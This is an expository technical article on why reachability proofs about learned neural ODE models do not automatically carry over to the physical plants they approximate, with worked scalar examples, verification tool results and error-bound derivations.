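# The soundness gap when systems are verified against learned neural ODE models

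## What does a reachability proof about a neural ODE establish?

A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, is a differential equation in which a neural network gives the rate of change of a system's state as a function of that state. Physicists often derive this function from known laws, but engineers who have recordings of a machine and no equations they trust can train a network to supply it. The trained network predicts how the machine will move from any starting state. Because the network is a formula with known weights, software can also prove theorems about it, for example that no trajectory starting in one region ever reaches another. Such proofs appeal to people who build cars, robots and power equipment, because tests alone cannot cover every case.

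A reachability proof about a neural ODE holds for the fitted equation, which differs from the equation that governs the machine. The soundness gap is the missing step between that proof and a conclusion about the machine.

Control engineers use the word "plant" for the physical system they want to keep safe. The plant's state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that changes according to ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of x and f is the true dynamics, which nobody knows exactly. If a controller acts on the plant, f also depends on the controller's input. The fitted model is ẋ = g(x), with g learned from data on the plant. The vector-field error at a state x is f(x) − g(x).

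The fitted model produces one trajectory from each starting state. The states that trajectories from a given set of starting states can occupy at time t form the model's reachable set at that time. Nobody can compute this set exactly for most nonlinear equations, so verification tools compute an over-approximation, a larger set that provably contains it. A sequence of such sets covering a time span is called a reach tube. A safety property specifies a region in which the state must stay. If the over-approximation lies entirely inside that region, so does the true reachable set, and the proof is complete. If part of the over-approximation lies outside the region, the result is inconclusive, because the model's trajectories may or may not enter that part.

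### Soundness, and of which system

Provable containment is called soundness. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) defines it for NNVODE, the first deterministic verification tool dedicated to neural ODEs. If F is the network, X₀ the set of inputs and Ω the computed output set, then Ω is sound if and only if F(x) lies in Ω for every x in X₀.

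This definition does not involve the plant or the training data. The reachable sets of a network trained badly, or on the wrong machine, are therefore just as sound as those of a good one. The paper's scalability study uses six randomly generated networks that represent no particular machine, and the definition applies to them unchanged.

Defining soundness with respect to the network is appropriate when the network is what people deploy. Neural ODEs entered machine learning in 2018 as a replacement for a stack of network layers, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues distinguish that use from the modelling of dynamical systems. An image classifier containing a neural ODE is itself the deployed product, so a sound result about the network applies directly to the product. The same is true of a neural network controller. A learned plant model stands in for another system, so an engineer also needs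 to know how well the model matches that system.

In the program logic described in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019), [α]P means that P holds after every run of a system α. The formula [α]P → [β]P means that if P holds after all runs of α, then it holds after all runs of β. If α is the fitted model and β is the plant, a reachability tool proves only [α]P. Concluding [β]P also requires a proof of the implication, which must rest on an assumption about β or a measurement of it.

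### Three plants and one controller

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also ran an experiment comparing learned plants with the equations they approximate. The task is adaptive cruise control, a standard benchmark in verification competitions. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), which later reused the benchmark, gives the full scenario. A car controlled by a neural network follows another car, which suddenly brakes at 2 m/s². For five seconds, the distance between them must stay above 10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the following car's speed, which is 52 metres at 30 m/s.

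The controller was the same for all three versions of the plant. The first version was the benchmark's original set of equations. The other two were neural ODEs trained on simulation data. One was linear, since its network had no activation functions and so reduced to a matrix and a constant, and the other was nonlinear, with tanh activations. The modellers specified by hand that the derivative of position is velocity and the derivative of velocity is acceleration, so each network only had to learn the dynamics of the other four of the eight state variables.

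The tool found all three versions safe. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call the three reachable sets "largely similar", though the original plant's is the smallest and the linear model's is the largest. The computation took 14.9 seconds for the original equations, 0.86 seconds for the linear model and 998.7 seconds for the nonlinear one, about 67 times as long as for the original. Replacing a plant's equations with a learned model therefore doesn't reliably make verification faster.

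A proof about the learned plant carries over to the original only if every state that the original can reach lies inside the set computed for the learned plant. The similarity of the sets does not establish this, because even a smaller set can lie entirely outside a larger one, as distances of 60 to 61 metres lie outside the range from 62 to 70 metres. The similarity also concerns only one of the quantities that describe the system, the distance between the cars, out of a state with eight components, and it holds for one controller and one braking manoeuvre. Each of the three sets also includes slack of unknown size, so some of the overlap may be between regions that no trajectory visits.

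Someone could settle the matter for this scenario by checking, at each time step, that the original plant's computed set lies inside the learned plant's. If it does, the original's true reachable set also lies inside the learned plant's computed set. But this check requires the original equations, and anyone who has them can verify the original plant directly, as the tool did here in 14.9 seconds. People have reason to fit a neural ODE when those equations are missing, and then they can only observe that two learned models agree. Models fitted to the same recordings can agree and both be wrong wherever the recordings contain little data.

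Even the "original plant" is a set of equations, of course. How a real car brakes is one more step away.

### What current verifiers report

TNODEV, which Sayed and colleagues published in June 2026, returns one of three verdicts. SAFE means the tool proved the property, FALSIFIED means it found a concrete counterexample, and UNKNOWN means it ran out of time or refinement steps.

The tool first looks for a counterexample. It simulates the neural ODE from selected starting states (the corners of the initial set, its centre and some random points) and stops if any trajectory ends outside the safe set. If none does, it attempts a proof. It encloses every state the neural ODE's trajectories can pass through in a rough tube and bounds the network's partial derivatives over that tube. It uses these bounds to build an auxiliary system with twice as many variables, whose solution gives a lower and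 an upper limit for each state variable. Solving this system once gives a box around the reachable set. If the box fits inside the safe set, the tool returns SAFE; otherwise, it cuts the initial set in two and tries again on each half.

Sayed and colleagues ran this on six benchmarks with between 2 and 12 dimensions, using three rules for choosing where to cut. Fourteen of the eighteen runs ended in SAFE and four in UNKNOWN, all four under the same rule. One of the benchmarks is the cruise control problem, whose plants are the two neural ODEs from the 2022 study, so its SAFE verdicts are theorems about those learned plants. With the better-performing rules, verification over a deliberately widened range of starting speeds took between 2.7 and 4.8 minutes for the linear plant and between 20 and 30 minutes for the nonlinear one.

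The procedure uses only the network's weights, the initial set and the safe set, with no measurements of the plant. As the initial set is cut into smaller pieces, the boxes close in on the reachable set of g, given enough computing time, but not on that of f. A FALSIFIED verdict is limited in the same way, because the counterexample is a trajectory of the neural ODE, which the plant may never follow.

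The probability that some verifiers attach to their results concerns the neural ODE, not the physical system. In *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020) start from randomly sampled initial states, search for the trajectory that strays furthest from the centre of the set, and report a tube that holds with a chosen confidence. That confidence is how sure one can be that the search has not missed a trajectory of the neural ODE. NNV3 (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the September 2026 version of the tool family that includes NNVODE, has both a sound mode and a probabilistic one. The probabilistic mode draws its samples by running the network, so its guarantee also concerns the network. NNV3 can also verify a network under small changes to its weights, but these are meant to represent rounding, numerical imprecision and hardware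 faults. A separate argument would be needed to show that an interval of weights is wide enough to cover what the network did not learn from its training data.

Numerical solver error, which *DeNOTS* (2024) treats as a property of the differential equation solver, is a separate gap. It is the difference between the computed and exact solutions of the fitted equation, and it would remain even if the fit were perfect. The software also has gaps. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that sound verifiers bound a full-precision network, whereas the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, whose results depend on the order of operations. According to *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026), few reachability algorithms have themselves been formally verified.

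### A correct proof and a diverging plant

An example in one dimension, small enough to check by hand, shows how far model and plant can part. Let the plant be

ẋ = −x + x³

and suppose that an engineer has measured x and its rate of change only between −0.5 and 0.5. The engineer fits a straight line through the origin by least squares. With data spread evenly over the interval, its slope is −1 + ∫x⁴dx / ∫x²dx = −1 + 0.15, so the fitted model is

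ẋ = −0.85x.

This is a linear stand-in for a neural ODE. As in the linear cruise control plant, the network reduces to a matrix.

The fit is good by the usual standards. Over the interval, the model accounts for about 99.4% of the variation in the plant's rate of change, and the vector-field error never exceeds 0.05. If both start from x = 0.5, after one unit of time the model is at 0.214 and the plant is at 0.208. Testing on new data from the same interval would not reveal a problem.

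When the state starts at x = 1.2, the model's solution is 1.2·e^(−0.85t). It reaches 0.5 at t = ln(2.4)/0.85 ≈ 1.03 and keeps shrinking afterwards, so the state enters [−0.5, 0.5]. This proof is complete and exact, and uses no over-approximation or numerical solver. Given this model, this starting point and a final time of 1.1, a verifier would correctly return SAFE. Its search for counterexamples could not reveal a mismatch between the model and the real system, because it simulates only the model.

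At x = 1.2 the plant's rate of change is −1.2 + 1.728 = +0.528, while the model's is −1.02, so the two move in opposite directions. Substituting w = 1/x² turns the plant's equation into ẇ = 2w − 2, with the solution w = 1 + (w₀ − 1)e^(2t). For x = 1.2 the starting value w₀ is about 0.694, and w falls to zero at t ≈ 0.59, where x becomes infinite. The plant therefore diverges well before the model provably reaches the safe interval.

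The model and the plant also disagree from other starting points. For all starts between 0.8 and 1.2, the model's exact reachable set at t = 1.03 runs from 0.33 to 0.50. By then, the plant has only decayed to 0.74 if it started at 0.95. If it starts at exactly 1 it stays there, and from any point above 1 it eventually escapes to infinity.

More data from the same interval would not have prevented the engineer's mistake, because even unlimited, noise-free measurements would give a slope of −0.85. A flexible network would follow the curve between −0.5 and 0.5 more closely than a line can, but the data do not determine the network's value at 1.2.

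*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) distinguishes the real subsystem, which is unknown, from the modelled one that is verified. It calls a model "safety-relevant" if it accounts for most of the real system's safe behaviours. A reachability proof about a neural ODE does not establish this property, and without it, "whether verification holds may be orthogonal to whether the system is safe."

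### Four claims that go by the name of safety

Papers on learned dynamics use "safe" and "guarantee" for at least four different claims. The claims differ in which system they describe and which assumptions they depend on.

A claim about the model states that every trajectory of g from the initial set stays in the safe region. Proving it requires only the model's weights and a correct algorithm. The SAFE verdicts above are claims of this type, and so is the result that −0.85x carries 1.2 into the safe interval. Some authors say explicitly that their results are about the model. *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) fits a neural ODE to noisy trajectories of an electrical circuit, examines how far inputs can steer the model and how far outputs reveal its state, and concludes that the findings are "local properties of the learned dynamics".

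A stronger but conditional claim is that the plant stays safe if f and g differ by at most ε throughout some region, called the valid domain. In the scalar example, the error is at most 0.05 on [−0.5, 0.5]. At either end of this interval the model moves inward at a rate of 0.425, so the plant must move inward at a rate of at least 0.375, and no plant trajectory that starts inside can leave. This theorem about the plant is exactly as certain as the 0.05 bound. It does not cover a start at 1.2, which is outside the valid domain. For plants whose state moves around more, one can widen the reach tube by the error that may have accumulated along the way.

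*ConDR* (2026) contains a theorem of the same form for backward reachability, the problem of finding the states from which a system can reach a failure region within a time horizon. The method trains a network V to mark out those states. V has to satisfy an inequality involving the Hamiltonian, a function that combines the slope of V with the system's dynamics. Suppose V satisfies the inequality for the modelled dynamics with a margin of ε, and the model's Hamiltonian differs from the true one by at most ε at every time in the horizon and every state in the whole space. Then the learned set contains the true one. In the one-line proof, the margin −ε cancels the mismatch +ε.

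All the difficulty is in the second requirement, which the theorem assumes. In the scalar example, f − g = x³ − 0.15x grows without limit, so no finite ε works unless V flattens out fast enough at large x.

Other work makes claims about the plant with a stated probability. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise, on recorded trajectories and uses no differential equation. The method scores each state by how badly the network reconstructs it, and the states that score below a threshold make up the predicted reachable set. A calibration step chooses the threshold so that, with high confidence, the probability of leaving out a reachable state stays below a preset limit. The observed miss rate stayed under that limit on an oscillator, a planar quadrotor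 and a high-dimensional reaction-diffusion system.

Unlike the confidence levels reported by Gruenbacher and colleagues and by NNV3, this probability refers to the system that produced the data. It requires the additional assumption that new trajectories come from the same distribution as the calibration data. If the calibration trajectories start between −0.5 and 0.5, the stated coverage (the probability that a new state lands in the computed set) does not apply to a trajectory that starts at 1.2.

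The weakest of the four is that no violation occurred in tests. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports trials of a wheeled robot that navigated a real indoor space with a shield, a safety layer that can override the learned policy. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of 18 episodes and never collided. Without the shield, the success rate was the same and the collision rate was 27.8%. The paper concludes that the safety guarantees carry over to the hardware as long as the safety sensors are calibrated.

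The trials are decent evidence that the shield does something, but weak evidence for a guarantee. If the 18 episodes are independent draws from one fixed distribution, observing no collisions rules out only collision rates above about 15%, at 95% confidence. Clean tests also provide evidence only about the conditions tested. In the scalar example, trials starting from states between −0.5 and 0.5 would never produce a violation, however many were run.

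## How can a neural ODE fit its data and have the wrong long-run behaviour?

To train a neural ODE, software starts the model at a recorded state, solves the equation over a short time interval and compares the result with the states the plant went through next. The average squared difference is the training loss, and the software adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. A low loss therefore means the model predicts the plant's short-term behaviour well from the recorded states.

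A system's long-run behaviour depends on other features of its vector field. An equilibrium is a state at which the rate of change is zero, and it is stable if trajectories that start nearby return to it. An equilibrium is stable if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian (the matrix of the vector field's partial derivatives) have negative real parts there, and unstable if any has a positive real part. With a single state variable, the Jacobian is the slope of the vector field. Attractors are the sets of states that trajectories settle into. The simplest are stable equilibria, but an attractor can also be a repeating cycle or the more complicated set found in a chaotic system. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction.

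A low loss doesn't guarantee correct long-run behaviour, partly because the data may lie far from the equilibria and basin boundaries, and partly because stability depends on the vector field's slopes, which can be wrong when its values are nearly right. For example, adding 0.02 sin(100x) to the right-hand side of ẋ = −x changes the vector field by at most 0.02, but it changes the slope at zero from −1 to +1, so the equilibrium there becomes unstable. The long-run error is small in this case because trajectories settle only 0.019 from zero.

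Training on longer trajectories is of limited help. According to *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026), neural ODEs trained over a few time steps are unstable in long simulations, but training over many steps takes a lot of computation and becomes unstable as errors in the gradients accumulate. Fitting the vector field directly, where it can be measured, may also produce trajectories that diverge later.

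### An invented attractor

Suppose the engineer in the scalar example replaces the straight line with a more flexible model and obtains

ẋ = −x + x³ − 0.2x⁵.

On the data interval from −0.5 to 0.5, this model's vector-field error is at most 0.2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.006, an eighth of the line's. But the model has stable equilibria at about ±1.90, and the plant has none there. Starting from x = 1.3, the model rises to 1.90 and stays there, while the plant goes to infinity at t ≈ 0.45. If the safety property is that x stays below 2, a verifier would correctly return SAFE for the model.

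Attractors can also be slightly out of place, which matters less. Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs*, trained networks on simulated trajectories of two species competing for food. Either species can drive out the other, so the system has two stable equilibria. The networks' trajectories converged to equilibria that were typically off by about 0.001, on populations of 2 and 3. The training trajectories had spent much of their time near the two true equilibria, so the data determined their positions well.

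### A missed basin

Many machines and natural systems have more than one attractor, and a recording may cover only one of the basins. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with the Duffing system, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. Its equations are ẋ = y and ẏ = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³, and the ball comes to rest at x ≈ ±3.16.

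Three kinds of model, including a neural ODE with two hidden layers of 40 units, were trained on four trajectories from one valley. The training was repeated 50 times for each kind. The models were then started from a grid of 100 states covering both valleys. All three kinds followed the training trajectories but failed to reproduce the other valley. Neural ODEs of the same design reproduced both valleys when the training data came from both, so the network was large enough for the task.

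More data from the first basin doesn't help. Göring and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which predict the next state directly, on increasing amounts of such data, and the error over both basins levelled off at a high value. Their theorem explains why. If a vector field matches the plant perfectly in the observed basin, altering it only inside the other basin leaves the loss unchanged, whichever loss one uses, because no training trajectory enters the altered region. Infinitely many vector fields therefore fit the observed basin perfectly and are wrong elsewhere.

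An experiment with recurrent networks suggests that training does not favour the right model. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that already reproduced both valleys and retrained each 20 times on data from only one. The error in the other valley rose about twentyfold, while the error in the first hardly changed.

Knowing the equation's form can overcome the problem. Göring and colleagues also tested SINDy, a method that builds the equation from a list of candidate terms. With the right terms on the list, SINDy recovered both valleys from data in only one, but it failed when the cubic term was missing. Engineers usually choose a neural ODE because they have no such list. It is unclear how often the problem occurs in practice because hardly anyone has tested for it. In a survey of 59 papers on learning dynamical systems, Göring and colleagues counted only three uses of a benchmark with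 several attractors.

Even when the data include both attractors, the learned boundary between their basins can be slightly wrong. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025), which concerns a type of recurrent network called a reservoir computer, points out that a small error at one time step can push a prediction across the boundary and send it towards the wrong attractor. In the competition model, Pacifico and colleagues started each trained network from 500 new states, and up to four of the trajectories ended nearest the wrong equilibrium. When they trained networks on samples of the vector field drawn from the whole region of interest, all 500 ended at the right one, even with only 200 samples. Good coverage can therefore solve the problem, but in that experiment it required measuring the rate of change throughout the region, including where trajectories seldom go.

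### A reversed sign

Suppose the plant is ẋ = 0.01x and the fitted model is ẋ = −0.01x. Their vector fields differ by at most 0.02 on [−1, 1]. If both start at 0.1, after one unit of time the plant is at 0.101 and the model is at 0.099. After 100 units, the plant is at 0.272 and the model is at 0.037. The plant leaves [−1, 1] after about 230 units, while the model stays inside it forever.

The difference would barely affect the training loss. For trajectories one time unit long, with starts spread evenly over [−1, 1], the mean squared error is about 0.00004. Measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would add more than twice that. The sign of the slope is certain only if the error in the slope is smaller than the slope's magnitude, but here the error is 0.02 and the magnitude is 0.01.

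The solver used in training can introduce an error of this kind even when the loss is exactly zero. For example, suppose the state of an undamped oscillator moves round a circle at one radian per unit of time and is recorded every 0.1 units. Euler's method, the simplest solver, moves from each state in a straight line along the model's vector field. That line has to cut across the circle to reach the next recorded point, so training produces a vector field that points slightly inward. When an accurate solver is applied to this model, the oscillation loses half its amplitude about every 14 time units. *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* (2025) studies this effect in a neural ODE fitted to an oscillator with a repeating cycle. Training stopped when the loss fell below 0.0001, and the distorted eigenvalues explain why such a model may not follow the cycle. Using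 a better solver at verification time does not remove the error, because it is now in the weights.

Undamped systems are especially vulnerable because their eigenvalues have a real part of exactly zero, and almost any error makes it positive or negative. In the predator–prey equations, for example, the two populations rise and fall forever along closed orbits. Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *MPINeuralODE*, fitted a neural ODE with about 67,000 parameters to simulated trajectories covering nearly six cycles each. The model fitted the training trajectories accurately, but from new starting states it spiralled instead of following closed orbits. An inward spiral would mean that the model had another attractor that the real system lacks. Their improved method, which adds more varied starting states and a physics-based penalty, lowered the mean squared error by 24%. They also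 describe a variant with only the penalty, which measures the model's distance from the known predator–prey equations. An engineer with only recordings would not have those equations.

An eigenvalue can also have the wrong sign when its true value is far from zero, if few observations lie near the equilibrium. In the competition model, both species grow quickly when their numbers are small, so extinction (the state 0, 0) is an unstable equilibrium with eigenvalues 2 and 3. Trajectories leave it quickly, and only 0.02% of the training observations lay within 0.25 of it. Pacifico and colleagues trained ten unconstrained networks, and none had an equilibrium close to that point. Adding a penalty to the loss created one, but in nine of ten networks its eigenvalues had the wrong signs, so the model's trajectories were drawn towards extinction in at least one direction. All these networks had the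 right signs at the other three equilibria, which the training trajectories did visit.

Using a model at a new operating setting carries a similar risk. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) analyse models that learn a whole family of systems differing in one physical parameter, such as an infection rate. The parameter usually affects only a few entries of the real system's Jacobian, but it can affect every entry of the network's, and the data do not determine these extra effects. They grow in proportion to the distance from the training range, so an eigenvalue can eventually change sign, and the model then loses or gains stability at a setting where the real system does not. Their remedy, which includes penalising the extra effects, improved predictions beyond the training range in their tests, but they still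 call the general problem "essentially unresolved".

### Wrong statistics in a chaotic system

In a chaotic system, nearby trajectories separate exponentially, so even an excellent model cannot predict the state far ahead. It could still get long-run statistics right, such as how often a load exceeds some limit. Lyapunov exponents, the average rates at which nearby trajectories separate or converge, are another long-run property to compare.

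In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) fitted neural ODEs to the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection. They trained on 10,000 points along one trajectory, and the model they examined most closely had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points. But its long trajectories looked unlike the real ones. Its exponent for how fast nearby trajectories separate was close to the true value of about 0.9, but its exponent for how fast they converge was far from the true value of about −14.5.

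Park and colleagues then trained networks of the same three designs to match the Jacobian as well as the values. Accuracy on values stayed comparable, but the statistics improved greatly. The table gives their reported distances between the true and learned distributions of states, and their reported errors in the set of Lyapunov exponents.

| Network | Distribution, values only | Distribution, with Jacobian | Exponents, values only | Exponents, with Jacobian |
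|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.012 |
| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.011 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.051 |

The theory behind this relies on shadowing, which means that every model trajectory stays near some real trajectory. For an idealised class of chaotic systems, this holds if the model is close to the plant in both values and derivatives. The real trajectory may be very unusual, though, and then the model's long-run statistics are still wrong. Park and colleagues found this in a one-dimensional map, where matching the Jacobian did not produce the right Lyapunov exponents.

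Their method also needs the plant's Jacobian, which recordings of states do not directly contain and which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. *Watch your neighbors* (2026) instead trains neural ODEs on how neighbourhoods of states evolve. This made the local dynamics more accurate and kept the long-run statistics competitive, but the paper leaves systems with many dimensions or unmeasured variables to future work.

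### Building stability into the network

If a model may invent instability, one can design it so that instability is impossible. *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2020) trains two networks together. One proposes a vector field ĝ. The other defines a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, like height above the bottom of a bowl. Wherever ĝ would not lower V fast enough, the architecture subtracts just enough of its uphill part:

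g = ĝ − ∇V · max(0, ∇V·ĝ + αV) / ‖∇V‖²

Here ∇V is the gradient of the bowl-shaped function V, and α is a positive constant. Then ∇V·g ≤ −αV at every state, so V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) and every trajectory approaches the equilibrium, whatever the network's weights. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to models that move in discrete steps and include randomness.

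This removes spurious instability and would also remove the false attractors at ±1.90, but the guarantee applies to g, not to the plant. *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022), which summarises the method, assumes that the unknown plant is stable. Without that assumption, the architecture can cause the wrong long-run behaviour it is supposed to prevent. For the plant ẋ = 0.01x, with V = x² and α = 0.02, the closest model that the constraint permits is ẋ = −0.01x, which decays to zero while the plant's state grows.

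A model with one globally stable equilibrium also cannot represent the second valley of the Duffing system, or the escape to infinity from 1.2 in the scalar example. If the engineer had data at 1.2, the training loss would stay high because no permitted model moves outward there. The constraint causes errors that go unnoticed when the instability is slow or lies outside the data.

A more modest constraint fixes only what people know about the plant. Pacifico and colleagues solve for part of the network's output weights so that the vector field is exactly zero at chosen points, and let the data determine whether those points are stable. With all four equilibria of the competition model fixed this way, all ten networks had the right signs at every equilibrium, including extinction, and no test trajectory ended at the wrong one. This method requires knowing where the equilibria are.

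### Why a verifier cannot notice

A verifier examines only the model. The fitted polynomial has an attracting equilibrium at 1.90, and ẋ = −0.01x has a stable equilibrium at zero, so proofs that rely on these facts are correct for the model.

No improvement to the algorithm can reveal how a plant behaves outside the range of its recordings. Suppose two plants behave identically between −0.5 and 0.5, but from 1.3 one stays below 2 and the other diverges. Recordings from the shared interval are the same for both, so the same training run produces the same network and the verifier returns the same verdict. A SAFE verdict would be wrong for the plant that diverges. Software could list the model's equilibria, and someone who knows the machine might recognise that it never comes to rest at 1.90, but that knowledge has to come from outside the model.

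A false alarm is easier to catch than a false SAFE verdict because it comes with a trajectory that can be tested on the real system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) searches a neural ODE for trajectories that violate a requirement. When a violation does not occur in the real system, the method adds it to the training data, which enlarges the region where the model is accurate. An architecture that forces the model to be stable removes errors that such a test would expose, and when the real system is unstable, it adds errors that lead to a false SAFE verdict.

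## How does an error in the vector field become a bound on trajectories?

To carry a proof from the fitted model to the plant, engineers usually rely on a number δ that bounds the vector-field error, so that ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ at every state x in the valid domain D, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. They may assume δ or estimate it from data. If the bound holds, a short calculation gives a region around the model's predictions that must contain the plant's state. The size of that region depends heavily on the method of calculation.

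### From an error bound to a differential inclusion

A differential inclusion is an equation that lets the derivative take any value in a set. The one needed here is

ẋ ∈ g(x) + δB

where B is the unit ball, the set of all vectors of length at most 1. A solution moves at the model's rate plus an error of length up to δ, and this error can change from moment to moment.

Every plant trajectory that stays in D is a solution of the inclusion. On such a trajectory, ẋ = f(x) = g(x) + (f(x) − g(x)), and the difference f(x) − g(x) has length at most δ because x is in D. A reach tube that contains all solutions of the inclusion therefore contains these trajectories too. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) prove this in *Neural Abstractions* as the soundness theorem for a neural abstraction, which is a network together with a proven error bound.

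The argument uses only the values of the vector field, not its derivatives, so it also covers plants whose equilibria or stability differ from the model's. However, the inclusion has many solutions that no single plant could produce, because it allows one error on the first visit to a state and the opposite error on the next, whereas f − g has only one value at each state.

### How fast the trajectory error can grow

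Let x(t) be the plant's trajectory and y(t) the model's, both from the same starting state, and let z = x − y be the trajectory error. Adding and subtracting g(x) splits its rate of change in two:

ż = [f(x) − g(x)] + [g(x) − g(y)]

The first bracket is the new error that arises at each moment, and its length is at most δ. The second is the effect of the error that already exists, since the model itself would move differently from x than from y. Suppose that ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖, where L is called a Lipschitz constant of g. Then the length of z grows at a rate of at most L‖z‖ + δ, and solving this gives the Grönwall bound:

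‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ (δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1)

If the two trajectories start a distance r apart, the bound increases by r·e^(Lt).

L comes from the model's weights, so δ is the only thing one has to know about the plant. But the bound grows exponentially with time, and a better fit delays this growth very little. The bound reaches a given size r at time (1/L)·ln(1 + rL/δ), so making δ ten times smaller delays this by at most ln(10)/L. According to *Differential Equations of Mathematical Physics* (2015), two systems with close vector fields stay close "only for logarithmic times at best".

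This is too pessimistic for many systems, because L measures how much the model's velocity differs between two states without regard to direction. The equations ẋ = 0.85x and ẋ = −0.85x have the same L, though trajectories of the first separate and those of the second converge. A one-sided Lipschitz constant μ takes the direction into account. It is a number for which

⟨g(x) − g(y), x − y⟩ ≤ μ‖x − y‖²

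holds for all pairs of states in the region. The angle brackets are the inner product, which is negative when the difference in velocity pulls the two states together. *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) gives simple examples: the field −cx has μ = −c, and a rotation has μ = 0 although its L is positive.

The derivation is as short as before. Half the squared length of z changes at the rate ⟨z, ż⟩, which is at most μ‖z‖² + δ‖z‖. Dividing by ‖z‖ shows that the length of z grows at a rate of at most μ‖z‖ + δ, so

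‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≤ (δ/μ)(e^(μt) − 1)

This is the Grönwall formula with μ in place of L, and the difference matters when μ is zero or negative. If μ = 0, the bound is δt. If μ is negative, the model is called contracting. Its trajectories converge, so old errors shrink as new ones arise, and the bound never exceeds δ/|μ|.

The bound is nearly tight for the wiggle 0.02 sin(100x), which made the equilibrium of ẋ = −x unstable. If the model is ẋ = −x and the plant has the wiggle, then δ = 0.02 and μ = −1, so the trajectory error never exceeds 0.02, and its actual long-run value is 0.019.

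For a nonlinear model, μ comes from the Jacobian A through its logarithmic norm, which Dahlquist and Lozinskii introduced independently in 1958:

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0

For the Euclidean norm, μ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2, as *Probabilistic Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Control Systems* (2024) notes. When A is the Jacobian of the vector field, the largest value of μ(A) over a convex region is a one-sided Lipschitz constant there. A tool that bounds a network's partial derivatives, as TNODEV does, therefore provides most of the information needed to calculate μ.

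A stable model is not always contracting in ordinary distance. The matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has both eigenvalues equal to −1, but its logarithmic norm is +4 because some errors grow before they decay. Measuring the second variable in units ten times smaller changes the logarithmic norm to −0.5 and makes the bound finite. But an error of δ in that variable then counts as 10δ, so the final bound is 20δ. No change of units helps in a region with two equilibria, such as the two valleys of the Duffing system, because trajectories resting at different equilibria never approach each other.

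### Staying inside the valid domain

All these bounds require the plant to stay in D, because δ bounds the error in the vector field only there. Engineers often want to prove that the plant stays in D, but some papers assume it. *Ambient Chain-Relation Reduction in Contracting Controlled Skew-Product Semiflows* (2026), for example, derives a Grönwall bound assuming that the solutions of both systems remain in a given set.

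The theorem of Abate and colleagues has the same condition in its definitions. They define a trajectory as one that stays in the region of interest, so a plant that leaves the region and comes back into an unsafe state is not a counterexample. Anyone who uses the result has to check separately that the plant cannot leave.

We can compute the tube for the inclusion as if δ held everywhere, because the network g has a value at every state. If this tube lies strictly inside D up to some final time, a first-exit argument shows, without circular reasoning, that the plant also stays in D until then. To leave D, the plant would first have to reach its boundary. Until that moment it would be in D, where δ is valid, so it would be a solution of the inclusion and would still be in the tube when it reached the boundary. But the tube does not touch the boundary during this time, so the plant cannot reach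 it.

The scalar example shows why the choice of growth rate matters. The plant is ẋ = −x + x³, the model is ẋ = −0.85x, and δ = 0.05 on D = [−0.5, 0.5]. Suppose the plant starts in [−0.4, 0.4]. The model has L = 0.85 and μ = −0.85, which give the following bounds. The last column is the true error for a start at 0.4.

| Time | Grönwall bound | One-sided bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
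| 2.5 | 0.434 | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 4.07 | 0.058 | 0.003 |

By the Grönwall bound, the plant's distance from zero is at most 0.4e^(−0.85t) + 0.059(e^(0.85t) − 1). This bound exceeds 0.5 soon after t = 2.5, after which the first-exit argument fails. The value of 4.07 at t = 5 guarantees nothing, because the plant might have left the region where δ is valid by then.

With the one-sided bound, the distance is at most 0.4e^(−0.85t) + 0.059(1 − e^(−0.85t)). This is a weighted average of 0.4 and 0.059, so it never exceeds 0.4. The plant stays in [−0.4, 0.4] forever, and its state ends up within about 0.059 of zero. Both calculations use the same model and the same δ.

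As just shown, the plant never leaves [−0.4, 0.4]. On this smaller interval the vector-field error is at most 0.0224, less than half its maximum on D. Repeating the calculation with this value as δ lowers the bound on the trajectory error from 0.059 to 0.026.

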